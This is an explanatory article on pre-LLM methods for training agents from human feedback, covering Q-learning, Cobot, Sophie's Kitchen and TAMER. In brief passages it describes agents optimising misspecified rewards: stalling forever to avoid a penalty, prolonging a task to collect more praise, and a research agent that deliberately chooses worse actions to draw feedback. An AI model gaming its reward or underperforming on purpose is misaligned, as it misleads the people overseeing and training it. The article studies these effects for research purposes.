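# Interactive learning from human feedback before large language models

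## What it means to train an agent by human judgement

Interactive learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person trains a program, called an agent, by approving or disapproving of what it does. A learning algorithm uses those judgements to change how the agent acts. The agent might play a video game or steer a robot. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child. Working systems followed from about 2001, in simulated worlds, simple games and small robots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version that companies now use to train language models, descends from these systems.

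Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good some behaviour was. It differs from a demonstration, in which the person performs the task, and from an instruction, in which the person states what to do next. A trainer watches the agent and reacts in real time, while a rater answers questions about recorded behaviour. In interactive shaping, a person trains an agent by giving it positive and negative signals while it acts. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where B.F. Skinner used it for rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour he wanted.

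### The parts of reinforcement learning

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One example is the simplified Pac-Man game that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The board is a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the remaining pellets. The *actions* are moves in four directions. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Eating a pellet adds 10 points, clearing the board adds 500, losing to the ghost subtracts 500, and every step subtracts 1. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often expressed as probabilities, such as moving left 70 per cent of the time and up 30 per cent.

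The agent's aim is the largest *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Griffith and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. If Pac-Man eats the first pellet on its third move and the second on its sixth, which wins the game, the undiscounted total is 514 points and the discounted return is about 489. With a discount factor of 0, the return from the opening position is −1, the penalty for the first step, and it is the same for every other safe first move that eats nothing. An agent with a discount factor at or near 0 is *myopic* and has no reason to walk towards a pellet two squares away.

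The *value function*, V(s), gives the return that the agent can expect on average from state s if it follows its current policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The *advantage* of an action is the gap between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that at some junction a left turn is worth 400 and a right turn 480, and the policy chooses each half of the time. The junction is then worth 440, so turning right has an advantage of +40 and turning left −40. Once the agent has learned to turn right every time, the junction is worth 480 and turning right has an advantage of 0. The points for each event in the game have not changed, but the advantage of a good move has shrunk because the agent has improved.

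At the start the agent knows none of these values and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method that several of the early human-feedback systems borrowed, the agent corrects its estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. With α at 0.5 and all estimates at zero, a move that eats the last pellet earns 509 points and raises the estimate for that move to about 255. The next time Pac-Man steps onto the neighbouring square, that step earns only −1, but its estimate rises to about 125 because the move now available has an estimate of 255. In this way, credit for the win spreads back, one step at a time, to moves the agent made long before. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods, for example,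 keep both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and make an action more likely when the result is better than the critic's estimate.

### When nobody can write the reward

Pac-Man comes with a score that can serve as the reward, but for most tasks a designer has to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples where it is not clear how to do this. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean. A designer can write an approximation, but the agent will then optimise the approximation, often without doing what the designer wanted.

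Small choices in specifying rewards can lead to behaviour the designer may not have intended. Knox, in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists discounting as one source of misaligned rewards, along with trial-and-error tuning and the addition of extra rewards to speed up learning. In the Pac-Man scheme, an endless run of −1 steps, discounted at 0.99, adds up to only −100, while losing subtracts 500. If every route to the pellets has less than about a 40 per cent chance of success, the agent does best to dodge the ghost forever. Without discounting, the penalty for stalling would grow without limit, and the agent should try for the pellets.

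Demonstration avoids the need to write a reward function. The agent can copy an expert (imitation learning) or infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). But someone has to be able to perform the task. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) give the examples of robots with more moving parts than a person can control through a simple interface, and helicopter flight, which takes an expert. Many systems that learned from advice at the time required it in a programming or scripting language, and a trainer may know that the agent has done badly without knowing what to advise because the cause is unclear. Judging is less demanding because the person only has to recognise good behaviour. In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) cite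 a game-playing agent that became better at its task than the people who trained it.

This section concerns feedback as the main training signal, rather than as a way to correct a system that can already do its job. Corrective feedback supplies the right action after a wrong one, and Najar and Chetouani found that researchers had mainly added it to systems already taught by demonstration. In one such system, a robot reproduced what its teacher had shown it, and the teacher corrected it when it chose a wrong action. Without those corrections, the robot would still have a policy, and the demonstrations would still define the task. Knox and Stone, by contrast, hid the environment's reward from their agent, so the trainer's approval was its only definition of success. Many systems fall in between. The Pac-Man agent of Griffith and colleagues learned from both the score and feedback, so the score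 could help offset a trainer's mistakes.

### Three readings of one judgement

When a trainer watches Pac-Man turn away from a ghost and presses a button marked "good", the algorithm needs a rule for interpreting that press.

The agent can treat the press as a reward. It converts the press to a number, adds that number to the game's own score or uses it instead of the score, and maximises the total over time. Through updates like the one above, the praise also raises the value of the earlier moves that led to the turn, which gives the agent an incentive to come back and earn it again. Cobot, a software agent in an online text world, and Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual kitchen in which people trained a simulated cook, both used this approach. One practical difficulty is choosing how many points praise should count for. When Griffith and colleagues tested the approach for comparison, they set a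 single piece of feedback to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The best value was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger, a game of similar size.

On a second reading, the press is a label on the action. It means that turning away was right in that state and implies nothing about earlier moves. Knox and Stone defend this reading by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the algorithm need not work them out again. In an early version from 1994, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti set the discount factor to zero. TAMER, Knox and Stone's own system, learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. Policy Shaping and SABL treat "right" and "wrong" as fallible evidence about which action the trainer wants. COACH, from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues' *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human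 Feedback* (2017), treats the label as an advantage, a judgement of the action relative to the agent's current policy.

The distinction between these two readings is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues class TAMER with the reward methods because it learns a function of the trainer's approval and maximises that function. It differs from Cobot because it does not add up future approval.

In the third reading, a rater watches two short clips of behaviour, known as trajectory segments, and picks the better one instead of pressing a button. This reading underlies the work of Christiano and colleagues, its successor *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and the RLHF systems that train language models. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. The algorithm fits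 a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would judge a behaviour, and trains the agent to maximise its output, so the rater never has to supply a number.

By the late 2010s, researchers who trained agents with live feedback had moved away from treating it as a reward. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers first used critique as a reward and later found it more efficient as information about the policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward the central theoretical contribution of this line of work. That does not settle which interpretation to use instead, since each is an assumption about how people behave and can be false of a particular trainer. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, whether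 an algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption about it. They add that the kind of feedback people give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH could go wrong under reward-like, label-like and advantage-like feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges under all three.

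### Inconsistent raters and scarce feedback

Two limits apply whichever reading a designer chooses. *Rater inconsistency* is disagreement between raters, or between one rater's judgements at different times, including plain errors. Griffith and colleagues model it with a number C, the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the best policy. At C = 1 all feedback is correct, and at C = 0.5 it carries no information. Christiano and colleagues similarly assume a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. Some variation is sensible, as when a trainer stops praising a move because the agent has mastered it, but an algorithm that assumes fixed standards will treat the change as a contradiction.

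*Feedback sparsity* means that people can judge only a small fraction of what an agent does. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, or about 109,000 an hour. The raters in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to answer a typical query. At that pace, a person would need about 90 to 150 hours to judge every decision the robot made in one hour. Modern agents can need thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as their reward.

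Live feedback also arrives late. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and in that time the robot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. Working out which earlier action the trainer meant is the problem of *credit assignment*. Silence is also ambiguous, because the trainer may be content, distracted or gone. TAMER makes no update when no signal arrives.

Designers can make a small amount of feedback go further by spreading one signal over several recent actions, or by training a model that extends a few judgements to situations nobody has judged. Both methods still need people, and *CueLearner* (2025) names the large number of human annotations as the main drawback of learning a reward from feedback, preferences or demonstrations. Which situations people judge also matters. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studied learning when only some states carry a reward label, using test problems small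 enough to try every possible choice of states; with 16 states and two labels, for example, there are 120 choices. It found that, at labelling budgets of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, the same number of labels produced policies of very different quality depending on which states received them.

Inconsistent labels are harder to correct for when feedback is scarce. Collecting several labels for the same action helps, but the number required climbs steeply as reliability falls. Suppose the odds that a move is right start out even and errors are independent. If labels are correct 80 per cent of the time, two "right" labels in agreement bring the odds to 16 to 1. If they are correct 55 per cent of the time, reaching those odds takes 14 in agreement. A trainer who can judge one decision in a hundred will rarely see the same situation 14 times, so the algorithm has to act on labels it cannot check. If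 it treats a mistaken label as reward, the error spreads to earlier moves through the value estimates; if it treats it as a label on an action, the error pushes the policy the wrong way; and if it treats it as a comparison, the error distorts the reward model that the agent then maximises.

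## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: how people use a reward signal

Cobot (2000) and Sophie's Kitchen (2006) used people's approval as the reward for standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. These algorithms usually assume that the reward follows a fixed rule and keeps coming for as long as the agent runs, and the two trials tested whether that holds when the reward comes from people.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, where users move between rooms, talk, and act by typing verbs such as "hug" or "comfort". Cobot was a program that connected to LambdaMOO like any other user from September 1999. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only reacted to users, answering questions about who interacted with whom and making small talk. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues then let it act unprompted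 and used reinforcement learning to find out which of these actions people liked (*Cobot*).

Cobot had nine such actions, including staying silent. Four introduced a topic, either by proposing sports or politics or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot built these from a noun or a verb phrase in recent conversation. It could also remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had not yet seen interact. It chose an action only every few minutes, because LambdaMOO users had little patience for a program that talked too much.

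Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted verbs that people were already using on it, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker rewards and punishments. The algorithm attributed any feedback that arrived before Cobot's next unprompted action to the most recent one, then passed credit back to earlier actions in the usual way. Some credit went to the wrong action, because Cobot also replied when people spoke to it. If a user hugged it for a good reply, the algorithm rewarded its last unprompted action, which might have been a remark about baseball.

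Cobot learned a separate policy for each user from that user's feedback alone, and chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. Isbell and colleagues decided against pooling everyone's feedback partly because people in the room wanted different things, a conflict that developers of language models later met among their own raters. A single learner that took the list of people present as part of its state would have had to discover that identity mattered, and some 250 present-or-absent indicators would have made the state space enormous. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), the fuller account, reports that training examples were scarce, at fewer than 700 a month. The designers also expected users to lose interest quickly if their training had no visible effect. They foresaw that a few people would give far more feedback than the rest, and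 did not want those people's tastes to determine how Cobot behaved for everyone.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of these users, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. One of them, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that drew feedback.

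Learning separately from each user left Cobot with little data on most of them. Twenty events spread over nine actions is about two per action, too few to reveal a preference, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. Cobot learned more from its few dedicated trainers. User M's policy chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. User S's policy, learned from 69 events, chose remarks about the room 38 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. When User M came into the room, Cobot's actions shifted towards roll calls, and when User M left they returned to a more even mix.

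Isbell and colleagues also compared how User M's rewards and the learned policy ranked the nine actions, and found almost perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because the algorithm had learned the policy from those same rewards. The agreement shows that User M was consistent and that the algorithm found the pattern, but not whether User M enjoyed Cobot's company more than before.

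A rising average reward usually indicates success in reinforcement learning, but Cobot's fell. The total amount of feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell, which suggests that people were responding less rather than turning against it. Isbell and colleagues offer two reasons. One is that tastes change. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and a feature that amused them when it was new could later irritate them. The other is that satisfied users stop responding, since they see no need to keep praising correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. As evidence for this second reason, they cite Users M and S, who both gave less feedback over the months even though Cobot was learning what they liked. For the first, they rely mostly on their own experience of LambdaMOO, though one of the learned policies also fits it. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had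 already been several, or when Cobot was repeating itself.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people use a reward signal when given one. In their computer game, the player trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The kitchen has a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. This small world has about 10,000 states, and a successful run takes many actions. A sample recipe in Thomaz's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006) has 28.

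Sophie learned by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. At that discount, a reward of 1 on the 28th action is worth about 0.0004 at the first, so a reward for the finished cake alone would barely help Sophie learn how to begin. Sophie had to learn mostly from the trainer's signals along the way. The game also gave a penalty of 0.04 for every state short of the goal. Disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven brought a penalty of 1 and restarted the attempt.

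To send a reward, the player dragged the mouse up to draw a green box or down to draw a red one, and the size of the box set a value between −1 and 1. Sophie kept acting while the player did this. Players could also start the drag on an object, and were told that this would let Sophie know the message was about that object. The algorithm discarded this information and treated the message as an ordinary reward. Thomaz and colleagues included the option only to learn what players were trying to communicate.

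Eighteen people took part, and the researchers paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake by herself afterwards. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale of 1 to 7, with a wide spread. A software error cut four sessions short, so some of the results cover only 13 people. All but one of the 18 taught Sophie the task.

On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation that Sophie earned more praise as she improved. Some players said in interviews that they thought praise would work better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players were encouraging Sophie as they would a person, or that punishment seemed to them to have no effect, since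 a Q-learning agent responds to a red box only by lowering an estimate, which the player cannot see. The bias is a problem for any agent that adds up future praise, because the agent may collect more praise by prolonging the task than by finishing it.

Many players also used the signal to tell Sophie what to do next. The instructions told them to use object messages as feedback, so most of these messages should have concerned the object Sophie had just used. For eight players, fewer than half did. As a stricter test, Thomaz and colleagues looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. Leaving either there is never an accomplishment, so they took praise for it to mean "pick this up", and 15 of the 18 players gave such rewards. Some players may have been confused, because a group said afterwards that they had not understood what the object messages meant to Sophie. Others said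 they had been pointing at the next thing to use.

Q-learning has no way to represent praise for an action that has not happened yet. Suppose Sophie turns from the table to the shelf, and the player clicks on the bowl and gives a full green box, hoping Sophie will pick it up. The algorithm credits the turn instead. If all the estimates start at zero, the estimate for turning rises by about 0.3 and the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero. This does little harm here because turning to the shelf was useful, but if Sophie had just made a bad move, praise meant for the next step would reinforce that move.

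Players sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action over whole sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between players. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, until many players were sending about one reward per action or more. In interviews, they said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping. Sophie seemed to improve in jumps, because the results of Q-learning often became visible only when an attempt failed and the agent started again. Thomaz and colleagues note that the rise in feedback is poorly timed for the algorithm, which gains more from rewards early in training than from the same rewards later.

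### Giving people more than one signal

If players were trying to say several things through one channel, separate channels ought to help. Thomaz added a guidance signal, which players gave by right-clicking an object to draw a yellow square around it. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action, and if a square appeared, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved that object. Left-click rewards worked as before.

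Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself on a shortened version of the task, ten with guidance and ten without. Guidance cut the actions needed from about 152 to 93. Ordinary players gained more. Those with the guidance signal needed 368 actions on average, against 816 for those without it, and failed attempts fell from about 19 to 12. Their agents also passed through half as many distinct states, so they spent less time wandering. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since pointing at the next object is closer to an instruction than to a judgement and gives the agent information it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Untrained people used the new signal well after a sentence or two of explanation, and this is the result that bears on the original study.

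In another version, Sophie looked in turn at the objects it was considering before it acted, so players could see when it was uncertain. Thomaz put this version online, and more than 75 people played the game. Nobody told players to match their guidance to Sophie's uncertainty, but the share they gave when it had at least three equally good options rose from 36 to 48 per cent.

Two further changes tested the explanations for the positive bias. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative feedback evened out when players could direct a reward at Sophie itself, separately from rewards for the task. This supports the idea that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. The other change made punishment visible by having Sophie reverse its last action, where possible, after a reward below −0.25. For instance, it would put down what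 it had just picked up. In an online comparison with 97 people, Thomaz found that these reversals cut the average number of failures from 6.9 to 4.4 during training, and from 6.4 to 3.9 before the first success. The total number of actions fell by 12 per cent, but this could be due to chance.

Later algorithms also used rewards for future actions. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* redesigned TAMER so that a trainer could object to a robot's intended action before it caused any damage.

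### Why feedback dwindled in one trial and grew in the other

Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline during a session, as it had with Cobot, but it rose. The trials differ in too many ways to isolate the cause by comparing them. Cobot's trainers were volunteers who had come to LambdaMOO to talk to each other. They shared the agent with everyone else in the room and waited minutes for each action. Sophie's trainers had the agent to themselves, a single goal, and payment that depended on the result. Sophie received roughly 77 rewards per 100 actions, while Cobot received feedback on 5 in 100. Pay and attention could easily account for that difference, but they explain the rise during Sophie's sessions less well, since the terms of payment stayed the same throughout.

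The samples limit what anyone can conclude about people in general. If the 18 players had been a random draw from some population, 15 out of 18 would put the share of that population who reward an empty bowl between about 59 and 96 per cent. So the habit is common among people like them, but the 69.8 per cent figure comes from one game with one interface, and a designer should not build it into an algorithm as a constant. Cobot had 254 users, but the evidence about satisfied trainers comes from only two of them. No one can repeat the Cobot trial, because it depended on a particular community at a particular time. Small samples are still enough to refute the assumption that human reward follows a fixed rule, and both trials refuted it.

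Cobot's users had five months to get bored, but Sophie's players had only a single session, so the second trial provides little evidence about boredom. Satisfaction is harder to judge. Users M and S tapered off as satisfied trainers would, but bored trainers would have done the same. Neither team tried to tell the two apart by making the agent worse, which should lead a satisfied trainer to start correcting it again but not a bored one. The rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen is not evidence against satisfaction, because players could end the session when they thought Sophie was ready. A satisfied player would have stopped, and the published trend leaves out the last quarter.

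The best-supported explanation is that people give feedback when they believe it works, and the evidence comes from within Sophie's Kitchen. In the same session and for the same pay, players sent more rewards overall, which were effective, while many of them gave up on the object messages, which had no separate effect. Several said the object messages did not seem to be working. An improving agent does more that is worth praising, which could explain the overall rise in rewards but not why players abandoned the object messages.

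The same belief may largely explain why users gave Cobot so little feedback. After twenty rewards from a user, Cobot's policy for that user was still close to random, and Cobot then mixed it with the policies of everyone else in the room, so the user saw little effect. Isbell and colleagues had feared that this would make users drift away, and they gave each user a separate policy partly to prevent it by speeding up learning. But with separate policies, no user's training benefited from anyone else's, so only the most persistent trainers could see much change.

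## TAMER: an agent that predicts its trainer's approval

Cobot and Sophie passed each reward back to earlier actions, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Knox and Stone (2008) argued in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) that feedback from an attentive person does not need to be passed back. Their system predicts its trainer's approval and acts on those predictions.

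### Why immediate approval can be enough

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board, and a row clears when blocks fill it. Suppose a player drops a piece over an empty cell. The score stays the same, but the buried cell keeps its row from clearing, and the stack may reach the top dozens of moves later as a result. An agent that learns from the score has to trace the lost game back to that placement. A trainer who knows Tetris sees the mistake at once and can press a key to signal disapproval before the next piece lands.

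Because the trainer has already weighed such consequences, Knox and Stone treat the press as a direct label on the recent action. They write the trainer's approval of action a in state s as a function, H(s, a). Each piece of feedback is a sample of this function, which makes estimating it a *supervised learning* problem, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The estimate, Ĥ(s, a), is a reward model, and it gives the policy directly:

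π(s) = the action a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

This amounts to a discount factor of 0. Some later variants instead added up the approval they expected in future, but Knox and Stone considered this unnecessary computation, since H already identifies the best action. The predictions only have to rank the actions correctly. If the trainer would give one placement 1.0 and another 0.4, predictions of 0.10 and 0.04 lead to the same choice. This matters because the predictions may still be too small after a short session of small corrections.

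The argument depends on a trainer who understands the task and can judge behaviour promptly. Knox and Stone accept that TAMER might need changes where behaviour is partly hidden or its results arrive late. Before one task, driving a car up a hill, they told the AI students and postdoctoral researchers among their trainers to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the top.

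Citing the Cobot trial, Knox and Stone described human reward as a moving target and guessed that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved. They therefore wanted a learning method that updates after every signal and gives recent signals more weight.

### The algorithm

TAMER's first version used a linear model. The programmer describes each state and action by a list of numbers, called features, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

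Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

For Tetris, 22 features described the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The model represented a placement by the changes it made to these numbers. All the weights start at zero, so an untrained agent plays at random. At every time step the agent then does the following:

1. It adds up the feedback, h, that has arrived since the last step. Trainers can press the approval or disapproval key several times to send a stronger signal.
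2. If h is 0, it leaves the weights alone.
3. Otherwise it calculates the prediction error for the judged action, δ = h − Ĥ(s, a), and corrects each weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδfᵢ, where α is the learning rate.
4. It observes the new state, predicts the trainer's approval of every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The effect of one key press can be shown with a model that has only two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column. Suppose the agent makes a placement that creates one hole and adds two rows of height, so the features are 1 and 2. With all weights at zero, the prediction is 0. The trainer presses the disapproval key once, so h is −1 and the error is −1. With α at 0.1, the weights become −0.1 and −0.2, and the prediction for a placement with the same features falls to −0.5. A placement that makes no hole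 and adds one row now has a prediction of −0.2, so the agent prefers it, although the trainer has never judged one like it. Because each judgement also changes the predictions for other placements, a few judgements can guide play in a game with more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards.

Step 2 matters because a trainer's silence is ambiguous. If TAMER treated silence as a label of zero, it would predict less approval for every good placement that a satisfied trainer let pass without comment. Because TAMER ignores silence, the agent can keep using what it has learned after the trainer leaves.

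Step 4 includes no random experiments, which most reinforcement-learning agents need to discover better actions. Knox and Stone found that the trainer's disapproval could make the agent explore without them. Each time the trainer punishes an unwanted action, the agent predicts less approval for it, until another action has a higher prediction and the agent tries that one. This fails if the trainer does not know about a good action, because the agent may never have a reason to abandon one the trainer is happy with. The Tetris instructions also explained how trainers could steer this search. If the agent was not making a move they wanted, they could punish more and praise less until it did, and then reward that move heavily.

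TAMER's code is similar to that of standard reinforcement learning methods. Knox and Stone published a recipe for converting Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the task's reward with the trainer's feedback h, and skips the update when h is 0. The programmer also removes random exploration and the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier moves, and considers lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or less.

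### Working out what late feedback refers to

Tetris pieces fell slowly enough for trainers to judge each placement while the next piece was falling, so the agent could apply every signal to the previous placement. The only drawback was that it might repeat a bad move once before the correction took effect. In Mountain Car, the hill-driving task, the agent made a decision about every 150 milliseconds, so it had made several more by the time a trainer reacted.

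Knox and Stone treat the delay between an action and the trainer's key press as a random quantity with probability density f(x), where x is in seconds. They assume that each signal refers to exactly one time step. Number the steps backwards from the signal, so that step i began tᵢ seconds before it and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The trainer meant step i if the delay fell between those two times, so the step's credit is the probability of that:

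cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The steps cover every possible delay without overlapping, so the credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot respond in less than 0.2 seconds. The density is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 per second, throughout that range and zero elsewhere. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive these credits:

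| Step, counting back | Seconds before the signal | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The agent then averages the features of these steps, weighted by their credits, and makes one update as if the trainer had judged that average. Because the model is linear, its prediction for the averaged features equals the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the separate steps. The agent cannot tell from a single signal which step the trainer meant, but over many signals the action the trainer cares about appears alongside different neighbours, so the agent can gradually learn which action it is. Knox and Stone acknowledge that trainers will sometimes have more than one step in mind, but expect little harm from this because the credit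 is already spread over several steps.

The formula handles only delayed feedback. Sophie's players often rewarded actions that had not happened yet, and this method would credit those rewards to whatever the agent had just done. Knox and Stone addressed the problem by telling Mountain Car trainers not to give feedback for actions they only anticipated.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task did not know how to program, and the researchers told none of them what features or learning method the agent used.

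The Tetris trainers practised for two runs before the one that counted. By the third game of that run, their agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game itself:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
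| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far sooner than the other methods, but the best of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better. After that the policies hardly changed, and later differences in score, including a single game of 809 lines, were mostly luck.

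Knox and Stone suspected that the algorithm was limiting the agents' performance. Some of the far stronger methods used the same kind of linear model, but they updated it in batches after many games, while TAMER made a small correction after each signal. The model might also be too simple to describe a trainer's approval, even if it could describe an excellent policy.

They also reported that TAMER, unlike comparable learners, did not get worse at Tetris after reaching its peak. Their evidence came from one of the researchers training it, because most of the recruits had stopped too early to test this. A robot that MacGlashan and colleagues later trained with TAMER did lose skill it had gained.

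In Mountain Car, the car starts between two steep hills without enough power to climb straight out, so it must rock back and forth to gather speed. The agent loses one point for every time step until the car reaches the top. Each trainer trained three agents for 20 attempts each, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. For comparison, they tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent to do well over the first three attempts and another to do well over all 20. On average, TAMER agents consistently beat the agent tuned for three attempts. During the first five attempts they also beat the agent tuned for all 20, and after that the two performed about equally well.

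The trainer made a considerable difference. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa(λ) agents, while agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for 20 attempts. Knox and Stone picked these groups by their results, so some of the gap is probably luck. Computing experience does not explain the gap, since the four trainers with no computer-science background did as well as the other 15, or marginally better.

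Knox and Stone concluded that TAMER reaches a good policy after very few attempts, but that a well-tuned agent learning from the task's own reward eventually does better. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, they tested eight ways of using a trained Ĥ to help an agent that then learned from the task's reward. The combined agents did better than either TAMER or reward learning alone, both at the end and over the whole of learning.

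### Getting trainers to give more feedback

The early drop in feedback was not limited to those nine Tetris trainers. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe TAMER's trainers as giving a lot of feedback early in training and very little afterwards.

Making the agent perform worse can bring back trainers who have stopped giving feedback. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues studied what changes how often trainers give feedback. One of their agents deliberately chose actions it predicted to be inferior whenever feedback became sparse. It received more feedback than an ordinary TAMER agent but performed worse. The extra feedback suggests that at least some of these trainers had fallen silent because they were satisfied rather than bored. The Cobot trial did not include this test.

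In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tried a gentler approach by showing Tetris trainers a bar graph above the board. One version showed the lines cleared in each game. Another showed the agent's uncertainty, measured by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. A control group saw no graph. The 51 trainers used their own web browsers and could come back as often as they liked for seven days.

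Both graphs kept people involved. Trainers shown the graph of lines cleared trained for 565 per cent more placements than the control group and gave 165 per cent more feedback. Those shown the graph of uncertainty gave 390 per cent more feedback than the control group. On these averages, the first group gave only about 40 per cent as much feedback per placement as the control group, so their larger total came entirely from training for longer.

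More feedback did not reliably produce better agents. After training, the control group's agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game, compared with 1,241.8 for agents whose trainers saw the lines cleared and 645.1 for agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant. If the poor result with the uncertainty graph is real, a likely reason is that any feedback on a board, good or bad, lowered the measured uncertainty of similar boards, so trainers could shrink the bars just by pressing keys. Li and colleagues compare this to a saying from management, "you get what you measure". They found that these trainers spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, where the researchers thought feedback would do little good.

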